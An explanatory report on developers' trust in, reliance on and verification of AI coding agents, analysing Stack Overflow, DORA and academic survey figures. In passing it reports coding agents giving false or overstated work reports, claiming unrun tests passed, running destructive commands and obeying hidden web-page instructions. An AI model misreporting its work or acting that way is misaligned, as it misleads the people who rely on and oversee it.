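# How much AI practitioners trust and verify the AI tools they use

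## What trust, reliance and verification mean and how they are measured

AI coding tools are programs that write, change and explain software. They run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Early versions suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Newer ones, known as coding agents, edit files and run commands over many steps before returning finished work. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the cloud agent in GitHub's Copilot. Scientists use such tools to write analysis code, and mathematicians use AI to look for proofs.

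AI tools make mistakes that often look like good work, so practitioners have to decide how much of the output to check. Practitioners here are people who build software or do research with AI tools as part of their job, including staff of AI companies. They can check a coding agent's work at several points.

### One task through a coding agent

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice if they press the order button twice. An engineer describes the bug to Claude Code and asks for a fix.

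Before the agent changes any code, the engineer can ask it for a plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in which the agent explores the project's files but normally can't edit the source until the engineer approves. The engineer can accept the plan, send it back or rewrite it in a text editor. Catching a misunderstanding takes the least work at this stage, for example when the agent plans to grey out the button without changing the payment code. Other companies' agents have the same step, including the one described in xAI's *Plan Mode*. The step is optional, and Anthropic's *Best practices* advises skipping it when a person could describe the whole change in one sentence.

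Permission prompts are requests for the engineer's approval before the agent takes an action. In manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A prompt is mainly a chance to check whether an action is safe, for example that it won't delete the wrong folder, and a safe action can still produce wrong code. Many users now see few prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most paid plans would start in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that look dangerous. Current versions start in auto mode on every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace a person's review of sensitive operations.

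The engineer can also read the diff, which shows the lines of code that a change adds, removes or alters. In manual mode, the engineer must approve or reject each edit as the agent makes it. Other settings let the agent edit freely, so the engineer can put off reading the diff and may never read it.

The engineer can also use tests, which are small programs that run the code and report a pass or a fail. One test could press the order button twice and count the payments. The agent can run the test too, and keep working until it passes. Anthropic urges users to supply such a check, because otherwise "you become the verification loop" and mistakes remain until a person notices them. If the agent wrote both the test and the fix, someone still has to check whether the test would have failed before the fix was made.

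When a coding agent stops, it writes a report of what it did. Developers who haven't followed each step often rely on this report, but it can be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the agents' own records. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that was false or went further than the records supported. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added some code and said the tables would now exist. The agent discovered its mistake only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Its new routine discarded every database command it received because each one began with a comment. When users challenged a false or overstated claim, clearing it up took 4.3 more messages on average.

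The last check is the code review of a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the shared codebase. Traditionally, another engineer does this review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that in projects that require approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the work can't supply one of them, so someone else has to review it. The project's automated workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default they don't run until a person approves them. But according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a project can let Copilot's review count towards the required approvals, though this setting is off by default.

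An engineer could do all of this checking, or almost none of it, and ship the same fix.

### Three things that come apart

In this report, trust is a person's stated or felt expectation that a tool's output is good enough to act on. Reliance is acting on the output, whether or not the person says they trust it. Verification is any check of the output, before or after use, such as reading it, running tests or looking something up.

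The distinction between trust and reliance comes from older research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on workload, time, self-confidence and the effort of using the machine as well as on trust. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, while another may doubt it but use it anyway because the shift is short-handed.

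Definitions of trust differ on how it relates to verification. An influential definition from management research, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whether or not you can monitor them. Some philosophers hold that monitoring rules trust out, because nobody can betray a person who is watching. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) sets out both views. For practitioners, it seems more useful to allow that a person can trust a tool and still check it, as people do with competent colleagues.

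Suppose a developer says in a survey that she distrusts AI-written code, but uses a coding agent every day because it is fast and her deadlines are based on using it. She reads every line that touches payments, skims the rest of the diff, and doesn't open the test files if the tests pass. Researchers would classify her as a sceptic from her survey answer, as a heavy user who accepts nearly everything from the tool's logs, and as a selective reader from watching her work. All three descriptions are accurate, but none of them shows whether she catches the bugs.

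Many developers are like her. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of the developers who used AI daily in its 2025 survey trusted it, so about half used it daily without saying they trusted it. The software company Sonar reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it (recording it in the project's history).

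Trust and reliance are also only loosely related in laboratory experiments. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people judge whether a field of small squares was more blue or more orange, then showed them an automated aid's answer and let them change theirs. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% correct to 100% for one group and got worse by the same steps for the other. Stated trust stayed flat in both groups and didn't differ between them, but people's willingness to switch to the aid's answer rose as the aid improved and fell as it got worse. The effect was modest (only the difference between the groups' trends was statistically significant, not either trend alone), and the analysis kept just 80 of the 139 people recruited. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*,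 reviewed studies that correlate the two across people and also found that the correlation was quite low on average, so a survey of trust is a poor way to learn who relies on a tool most.

### Calibrated trust and automation bias

Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the machine can do. A loose link between trust and use is therefore not in itself a reason to try to raise trust. In their account, overtrust leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't step in. Distrust leads to disuse, as when a group of paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

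A practitioner's trust in an AI tool is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's reliability on the task at hand. Matching the tool's average reliability is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 95 in 100 small fixes right and 65 in 100 changes that span several systems. A developer who does equal amounts of both and expects 80 in 100 across the board is right on average, but she will check the small fixes more than she needs to and accept too many of the large changes. Lee and See use "specificity" for trust that tracks particular functions and moments, and "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Calibrated trust needs both. It also has to adjust when the tool changes, and coding agents change every few months.

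Baltes and colleagues take a further condition from philosophy, that trust should rest on sound evidence. Trust can be at the right level by luck, with no evidence behind it, or it can rest on evidence that turns out to be false, such as a forged performance report. An agent that says tests passed when it never ran them gives the developer this kind of false evidence.

People who readily trust machines can still be good at noticing when they fail. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the participants who scored highest on a scale of complacency towards machines detected 53% of the automation's failures, while the low scorers detected 19%. They tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting to what a machine can do.

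Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Unlike overtrust, it is a matter of behavior, so even people who say they distrust a tool can show it. A developer who reads only a tenth of her agent's code may be checking too little, or she may have picked the tenth that needed checking. Telling the difference requires knowing where the errors were and whether she would have caught them, and most of the available evidence doesn't include that information.

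### What surveys, usage records and experiments can show

Surveys are the most direct way to learn what large numbers of people expect of a tool and why they do or don't check it, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46% of developers distrust the accuracy of AI output, while Sonar reports that 96% do not fully trust it. The samples differ, but so do the questions, and someone can lack full trust in a tool and still be quite content with it. Wording can also change between years. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow asked a yes-or-no question about AI use until 2025, then asked how often people used it. Comparing those years requires converting the frequencies into yes or no, and part of any rise may come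 from the new question.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Stack Overflow's survey is open to anyone, and the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so Our World in Data warns that the respondents aren't a random sample of developers. Waters (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow Survey* that the site's most engaged users were the most likely to see the invitation and respond. It's hard to say in which direction this skews the results. People who still visit a site of human-written answers may think less of AI than those who left, but that is a guess. The 2025 survey had over 49,000 responses, but a large sample doesn't remove the bias. Some companies try to correct for it. JetBrains, for example, weighted the answers of the 24,534 developers in its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) to offset the surplus of JetBrains customers, though weighting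 can only correct imbalances that are measured.

Surveys rely on respondents' memories, which can be wrong even when the respondents are honest. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked scientists to describe one recent task and how they judged the result, and they present the answers as self-reports. They also can't give a response rate, because anyone could pass the link on. Many of the field's surveys are also dated. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 surveys and found that most concerned ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot and looked at short-term effects. Only four covered quality assurance, and there was notably little work on coding agents. Much of the survey evidence on checking therefore concerns tools that suggested code, before people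 began handing over whole tasks.

Usage records, which a tool logs automatically as people use it, don't depend on users' memories. They cover ordinary work on real projects, and far more of it than any survey does, but they don't show why a user took each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them click by reflex. That may well be right, but the company also says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. The log entry is the same in both cases. Logs also miss whatever happens outside the tool, such as an engineer opening the changed files in another editor or trying the order button by hand.

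Baltes and colleagues criticise studies that measure developers' trust by how often they accept AI suggestions. They argue that time pressure alone can raise the acceptance rate, and that even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether the trust was appropriate.

Experiments can measure how many people find a known error, which the other methods miss, because the researcher plants the error. But experiments are less realistic. Holland and colleagues' participants were online workers paid four Canadian dollars to look at coloured squares. Anthropic came closer to real work when it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Yet the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, which could make them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which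 could make them careful, and the study's design can't separate the two effects. Physiological measurements might help. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes how research on self-driving cars already uses eye tracking and skin conductance alongside questionnaires, and an eye tracker could at least show whether anyone looked at the diff.

### Who pays for the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Stack Overflow sells knowledge written and vetted by people, and AI tools compete with it directly. In Vukovic and colleagues' survey of 57 developers at a technology company, AI assistants had mainly replaced Google Search and Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow therefore benefits from a headline about record distrust of AI. Sonar and CodeRabbit sell automated code checking, so they benefit from the finding that AI-written code needs more checking. Sonar promotes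 automated code review in the same post that reports its "trust gap". Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, concluded from its study of permission prompts that people review them poorly and that its own software does better. It published the study to announce that the software would take over the reviewing.

Some academic research also comes from companies that sell AI tools. Baltes and colleagues note that employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon co-wrote several of the studies that equate trust with acceptance. Four of the seven people who wrote the study of unfaithful work reports are at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Vukovic's team is at IBM, which sells a coding assistant.

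The sellers' research is still useful, because only they hold the usage records and hardly anyone else can afford a thousand testers. A commercial interest also tends to affect which questions a company asks and which numbers it publicizes more than it affects the counts themselves. The companies' interests also conflict, since Sonar wants customers to check more code and Anthropic wants them to approve fewer actions by hand. Both still report that people let a good deal of AI output through without checking it properly, and their agreement is stronger evidence than either company's figure alone.

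## Stack Overflow and DORA: what developers say about trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, asks its own questions about trust in AI in a yearly survey of people who build and operate software. Both surveys show AI use rising steeply. Their trust figures are harder to interpret because the questions keep changing and because the two surveys' figures moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2025.

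### How widely and how long developers use AI

The share of Stack Overflow's respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The better-known figure of 84% for 2025 includes people who only planned to use them. In 2025, 47% of respondents used AI tools daily. Stack Overflow polled almost 900 of its users in February 2026, with questions it designed with OpenAI, and 58% said they used AI at work every day. Daily use was most common among early-career developers, at 68%, compared with 56% of experienced developers. Use of coding agents grew faster, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to 59% in a small poll in April 2026.

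In Stack Overflow's full 2026 survey, 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). Of those who use any AI tool every day, 26% spend one to two hours a day with it, 24% two to four hours, and 31% four hours or more. Elsewhere the company reports that 80% of all respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, but this appears to come from the same figures, with the restriction to daily users left out.

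DORA's 2025 figures for AI use are higher than Stack Overflow's. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025), Google's summary of the DORA survey, reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work, up 14 percentage points in a year, and that they spent a median of two hours a day using it. The executive summary of DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 95% of respondents "now rely on AI", a figure that may come from a different question.

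The growth is too large to come from changes in wording, but its exact size into 2026 is uncertain. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow now asks about AI "in your role at work" rather than in the development process, and that it no longer asks whether respondents are professional developers.

### What Stack Overflow asked in 2026

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered the question on trust. Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of them had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Taken at face value, these figures mean the share of respondents with some trust in AI nearly tripled.

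But Stack Overflow had changed the question. In its *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), it asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 it asked about "the output from AI tools or AI agents" and replaced the scale with statements about when the respondent trusts it. The table lists each year's answers, roughly from most to least trusting.

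| 2025 answer | Share | 2026 answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3.1% | I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% | I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 21.6% | I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% | I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
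| Highly distrust | 19.6% | I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| | | Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Answers on the same row mean different things in 2025 and 2026. Suppose a developer finds that AI-written code is often wrong in small ways, so she uses it only where a quick test will expose a mistake. In 2025 she would probably have picked "somewhat distrust". In 2026 the answer that describes her best is "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Stack Overflow would count her as distrusting AI in 2025 and trusting it in 2026, even though her opinion and habits hadn't changed.

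The share of people who trust AI in the 2026 survey depends on which answers count as trust. In that survey, 949 people, or 6.6%, trust it with important work decisions. Another 2,329 trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, which brings the total to 22.9%. Stack Overflow's total of 87.2% counts everyone whose answer began "I trust it", including the 6,872 who trust output they can easily verify and the 2,326 who trust AI with low-risk tasks only. Neither the 22.9% nor the 87.2% can be soundly compared with the 33% who highly or somewhat trusted AI in 2025. The first comparison would suggest that trust fell by ten points, and the second that it rose by more than fifty.

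Conditional answers arguably count as trust, since a developer who trusts AI with small scripts but not with payments may be well calibrated. The answer about easy verification is weaker evidence of trust, because someone could accept a stranger's arithmetic if it were easy to check. Respondents could choose only one answer, so the results can't show how many people apply both conditions. Stack Overflow's summary combines the two, describing the 48% as people who trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks".

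The two questions also seem to have reached different people. In 2025, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI. Given how many respondents were in those two groups, trust among all AI users would be at least about 36%, even if nobody who used it less often trusted it. The published total was only 33%, so it probably included people who didn't use AI. In 2026, only 74 people chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", so either few non-users saw the question or they picked another answer. If few saw it, reported trust would have risen a little even with the old wording.

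Stack Overflow's question about attitudes changed much less, so it gives a better idea of what happened. Favourable views of using AI tools rose from 59.7% of respondents in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026, and unfavourable views rose from 20.4% to 21.5%. The "very favorable" share rose more, from 22.9% to 31.6%, but the 2026 survey changed "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have pushed some people who simply liked the tools into the top answer. If trust had nearly tripled, favourable views would probably have risen by more than 2.3 points, although plenty of people like tools that they still check carefully.

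How developers use AI also fits the conditional answers. In 2026, 67% of those using AI for development used it to generate code in areas they knew, and 61% to debug, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Code in a familiar area is easier to check, and a mistake there usually does less harm than one on a live system. Stack Overflow didn't ask how often developers checked the AI's work, which the next section covers.

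### Why 2025 has three trust figures

Articles about the 2025 survey say that either 29% or 33% of respondents trust AI, and Stack Overflow has since published a third figure, 31%. The published answers support 33%, since 3.1% of respondents highly trusted AI's accuracy and 29.6% somewhat trusted it, for a total of 32.7%.

The 29% appears in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which describes a fall from 40% "in previous years". The figure almost certainly counts only the "somewhat trust" answers, with the decimal cut off, and so excludes the people who trusted AI most. The 40% fits the same explanation, since The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives total trust in 2024 as 43%. Stack Overflow's *AI adoption is accelerating, but trust is declining* gives both 29% and 33%, in consecutive paragraphs, without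 explaining the difference.

The 31% is harder to explain. Stack Overflow's 2025 press release gave 31% as the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, so someone may have copied the wrong number into the 2026 results, though this is a guess. Choosing between 29%, 31% and 33% hardly affects the supposed rise to 87%, but it matters for the smaller change the year before. Comparing the full 43% for 2024 with the partial 29% for 2025 gives a fall of 14 points, when the fall on matching answers was about ten.

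Other 2025 figures need similar care. In the results, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% that debugging AI-generated code took longer. Stack Overflow's blog post swaps the two percentages. The press release also reports that three quarters of users said "they don't trust AI answers". Stack Overflow had asked them when they would still turn to another person if AI could do most coding tasks, and the most popular answer was when they didn't trust the AI's answer. The 2025 headline about distrust therefore came from a conditional answer, as did Stack Overflow's 2026 headline about trust.

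### The fall before 2026

The share of Stack Overflow respondents who trust AI's accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share who distrust it rose from 31% to 46%. Stack Overflow's phrase "in previous years" suggests that trust in 2023 was close to its 2024 level. Favourable views of AI also fell, from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025 according to Tech.co's *Survey*, even as use almost doubled over the same years.

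Stack Overflow has since suggested that trust fell partly because of a neutral option, which it says was new in 2025. This is unlikely to explain much of the drop. In 2024, 43% of respondents trusted AI and 31% distrusted it, which left 26% who did neither, so respondents already had some way to avoid taking a side. In 2025 this group shrank to 22%. A new neutral option that drew people from both trust and distrust would have made the group grow, and it wouldn't have raised distrust by 15 points.

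Trust in AI also fell among people learning to code, from 49% to 37%, although the share who highly trusted it rose from 4% to 6%. This makes it less likely that a change in the mix of professionals and students explains the whole fall. The tools were not necessarily getting worse, since people were using them more, often on harder work, and may have run into more of their mistakes.

### DORA's figures

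According to its *Survey Questions*, DORA asked respondents in 2025 how much they had trusted "the quality of AI-generated output at work" over the previous three months. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals took part in the survey, in June and July. Salva reports that 4% trusted it a great deal, 20% a lot, 23% a little and 7% not at all, which leaves 46% for the middle answer, "somewhat". The scale had no option for active distrust, so DORA's 30% with little or no trust can't be compared with Stack Overflow's 46% who distrust AI. DORA's executive summary also describes the 30% as doubting AI-generated *code*, although the question covered AI output of any kind.

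Google presents these results as a "trust paradox", in which developers use AI heavily and benefit from it but don't fully trust it. Part of the paradox comes from Salva counting the middle answer for reliance but not for trust. He includes the 37% who chose "a moderate amount" when he says 65% of respondents rely heavily on AI, but leaves out the middle answer on trust to get 24%. Stated reliance and stated trust were about equally strong when counted the same way. With the middle answers included, 65% rely on AI at least moderately and 70% trust it at least somewhat; without them, the figures are 28% and 24%.

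For a later report on AI capabilities, DORA's *Survey Questions* combined reliance, trust and how often people turn to AI for a task into a single measure of "AI adoption". This is reasonable because the answers tend to go together, but DORA's estimates of adoption's effect on a team therefore can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of trusting it. Reliance and trust may also be more closely linked on a questionnaire than at work. Someone who has just said that they rely on AI a lot may not want to add that they don't trust it, and laboratory studies that record behaviour find a much looser connection.

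DORA's trust figures improved in the year that Stack Overflow's fell. TechTarget reports that the share of respondents with little or no trust in AI dropped from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. It also gives totals for those who trusted AI, 87.9% in 2024 and 70% in 2025, but these aren't comparable. The 2024 total must include people who trusted AI "a little", since 39.2% reported little or no trust that year, while the 2025 total excludes them. With them included in both years, the total rose from 87.9% to 93%. Crouse (2025), in *Google DORA Research*, gives 49% for "somewhat", which would bring the total across all of DORA's answers to 103%.

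Even between matching answers, the improvement is uncertain because DORA also changed the question's wording. DORA's 2024 *Survey Questions* asked about AI-generated code in development work and let respondents answer that they didn't know or that the question didn't apply. The 2025 version asked about any AI output at work, including emails, meeting notes and summaries, and offered neither of those answers. People may well trust an AI summary of a meeting more than AI-written code.

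It is also unclear what some respondents mean when they say they don't trust AI. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that the barriers to trust include deskilling, lost jobs and malicious use as well as wrong code. A developer could think a tool's code is excellent and still say they trust it "a little" because of what it might do to the profession. Stack Overflow's 2025 question avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about accuracy, but its 2026 question doesn't mention accuracy.

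DORA doesn't appear to have published its 2026 annual survey, so there is no second source for what happened to trust this year.

### Who answers, and which trends hold up

Stack Overflow draws most of its survey respondents from its own audience, which is changing. In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more to check the sources behind AI answers. People who come to check AI answers may therefore make up a growing share of regular visitors. The number of responses also fell, from over 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903. Differences between the years' results therefore partly reflect changes in who responded.

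Overall trust also depends on which countries respondents come from. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If ten in every hundred respondents had been from India instead of Germany, overall trust would have been about three points higher with no change in anyone's opinion. Stack Overflow's 2026 percentages are unweighted, so they don't adjust for shifts like this.

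The survey also grew from 62 questions in 2025 to 103 in 2026, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the one on trust. Those who did may have stronger views on AI, for or against, than those who skipped it or quit the survey. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) acknowledged the length and asked people to share the survey, so some respondents presumably heard about it from others. The survey software also blocks people in several countries, including Iran and Cuba, though that is unlikely to change the totals much.

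The evidence that trust fell from 2024 to 2025 is fairly strong for the people who answer Stack Overflow's survey. The fall is several times larger than a plausible change in the mix of countries would produce, and attitudes toward AI tools also became less favorable. It is doubtful that developers in general lost trust that year, because DORA's respondents reported more trust. The results probably differ partly because DORA changed its wording and partly because its respondents include product managers and others who may write little code.

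The evidence for 2026 fits a modest rise in trust, no change or even a small fall. A rise seems most likely because AI tools improved a great deal and people used them more, but this is an inference from those trends rather than a measurement of trust. Next year, Stack Overflow could measure how much of the jump came from the wording by asking a random half of its respondents the 2025 question and the other half the 2026 question. This would also restart the old series.

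Very few developers trust AI without reservation, and this conclusion depends less on question wording than any other. In 2025, 3.1% of Stack Overflow's respondents highly trusted the accuracy of AI, and 4% of DORA's trusted its output a great deal. In 2026, after another year of rapid improvement in the tools, 6.6% trusted it with many tasks, including important decisions.

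## A survey of 203 coding-agent users: what developers check and what they skip

The most common answer about trust in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey was that developers trust AI output when they can easily verify it. The most detailed survey of how often they do verify it comes from Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked 203 users of coding agents how they check the code an agent writes and how closely they look at the actions it asks to take, such as running a command or reading a file. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code, but these users were about as likely as the others to approve some actions without a close look.

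### Who answered, and who was screened out

Wu and colleagues ran the survey for five weeks in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Respondents could earn six dollars for completing a questionnaire that took 20 to 30 minutes. The questions covered how independently they let agents work, how they reviewed code, how often they approved seven types of action "without close review", which safeguards they used and which security problems they knew about.

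The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They first dropped 122, mostly because they were duplicates, were incomplete or failed an attention check. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. Completion times among the LinkedIn recruits fell into two clusters, so the researchers then excluded the 251 who finished in under 13 minutes. Finally, they inspected 38 suspicious responses by hand and removed seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

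Strict screening makes sense when AI agents can pass attention checks and collect the six-dollar payment. But it kept only 124 of the 492 LinkedIn submissions, compared with 79 of the 91 from Prolific, and probably removed some real developers who were in a hurry. People who rush through a survey may well rush through permission prompts too, so the results may make developers look more careful than they are. The main results were in the same direction for the LinkedIn and Prolific groups, which is reassuring.

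Half of the respondents used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code. Most lived in the United States. Only 53% gave software developer or engineer as their job, so the results describe people who code with agents more than they describe software developers in general.

### How they review code

When reviewing an agent's code, 63% of respondents compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect diffs and 53% try to understand the approach behind the changes. All three checks need a person's judgment. Only 38% rely on automated tests, which is surprisingly low given that tests take little effort to repeat. Fewer rely on another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

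In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep pace with the code agents produce. More than half found large changes difficult to review, and about half had difficulty spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% said that reviewing agent-written code was generally not challenging.

Some developers look for warning signs instead of reading everything equally closely. When a pull request contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% of respondents paid more attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

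### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the 105 people who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code did so, compared with 67% of the other 97.

The difference is not statistically significant (p = .383). If the two groups were really the same, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 38% of the time. But the survey was too small to show that they are the same. If 67% is the true figure for the less careful reviewers, the data fit anything from about 45% to about 74% for the careful ones, so careful reviewers may be somewhat more careful about actions as well. The survey does show that people who review code carefully are not reliably careful about approving actions, since well over half of them often let some type of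 action through.

This matters because reviewing the code can't reveal everything an agent did. While fixing the bug that makes the online shop charge customers twice, the agent might open a file containing the payment system's password, or run a command that deletes real orders from the database. The finished diff could still contain only a correct fix, and an engineer who read every line would approve it without knowing that the orders were gone. The agent might also follow hidden instructions in a web page it reads, again without leaving a trace in the code.

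Reviewing a diff and answering a permission prompt also take different skills. An engineer reviewing a diff is judging code that already exists and can return to it later, while an engineer answering a prompt has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of a task. Respondents seemed to watch mostly for problems that show up in code. The most common reason for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Only 20% kept or audited a log of their agents' actions, so most would have had little record to consult afterwards.

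Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. These associations were modest, and were among only six of the 76 tested that were statistically significant. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. Alternatively, people who like to see exactly what changed may be careful about both code and actions.

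The 64% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. Approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it is sensible, and the researchers treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They also didn't ask about lists of pre-approved commands. Because Claude Code was moving to auto mode at the time, some respondents may have seen few prompts in the month they were describing. Self-reports can't establish how much attention people pay to the prompts they do see. Logs and tests that plant a dangerous command are better ways to measure that.

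Respondents rated how independently they let agents work in 11 kinds of activity, from planning to testing. Differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation in these ratings, while average differences between activities accounted for only 2%. One might expect the activity to matter more if everyone matched their trust to the task. It could still matter in ways that differ from person to person, since the remaining 70% combines this kind of variation with measurement error. People who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they compensated with extra safeguards.

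### Knowing about the risks

Perhaps the strangest result is that people who knew agents can cause harm were more likely to skip close review. Of the 147 respondents aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such awareness.

Wu and colleagues express this difference as an odds ratio. Odds compare the number of people who do something with the number who don't. In the aware group, 103 people often approved actions without close review and 44 didn't, so the odds were about 2.3 to 1. In the other group, 20 did and 26 didn't, for odds of about 0.8 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3, which fell to 2.76 after the researchers adjusted for how often people used agents, how long they had used them and how they were recruited.

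Aware developers were about 1.6 times as likely as unaware ones to approve without looking closely (70% versus 43%). The odds ratio is much larger, at 2.76, because the behaviour is common, and for common behaviours odds ratios are much larger than ratios of percentages. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.32 to 5.78, partly because the unaware group was so small.

The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether learning about risks makes developers careless. Developers who approve everything may instead see more go wrong and so know about more incidents. How developers use agents could also explain both the carelessness and the knowledge of incidents. Those who hand large, messy tasks to several agents at once will probably face more approval prompts and run into more problems, and adjusting for how often they use agents only partly accounts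 for this. Some people may also be more willing than others to tick boxes or admit to bad habits.

The result counts against the idea that awareness is enough to make people check. So do the answers of the 65 respondents who work on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported more approval without close review than other respondents for six of the seven types of action. More concerned respondents were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but they weren't more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

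### Two other surveys on reading code

Other surveys give different figures for how many developers check AI-written code. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and found that 25.0% thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 developers, 48% said they always check AI code before committing it. Much of the difference comes from how the surveys define checking.

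| Survey | What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | Thoroughly read every line before running it | 25% |
| Sonar | "Completely agree" that they always check before committing | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues | Carefully review most or all agent-written code | 52% |
| Sonar | "Completely" or "somewhat" agree that they always check before committing | 75% |

Running code before reading it can be reasonable. A developer can run a draft on her own computer, see that it fails and throw it away unread. Mistakes matter more if they are still there when she later commits the code. Sonar also didn't define "check", so a quick test run could count as one.

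Sonar's 48% leaves out the 27% who somewhat agreed that they always check. Somewhat agreeing with "always" is ambiguous, but most of these people probably check most of the time. Only 14% disagreed. The company's claim that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code similarly counts everyone who didn't completely agree that the code is correct, including many who have a fair amount of trust in it.

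In Latif and colleagues' survey, 44.8% of users read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. The most common check was to run the code and look at the output (73.3%), while 26.7% used unit tests, which test small pieces of a program separately. Experienced programmers were much more likely to read every line. Of the 29 people who did so, 21 had at least eight years of programming experience, although only about a third of the sample had that much.

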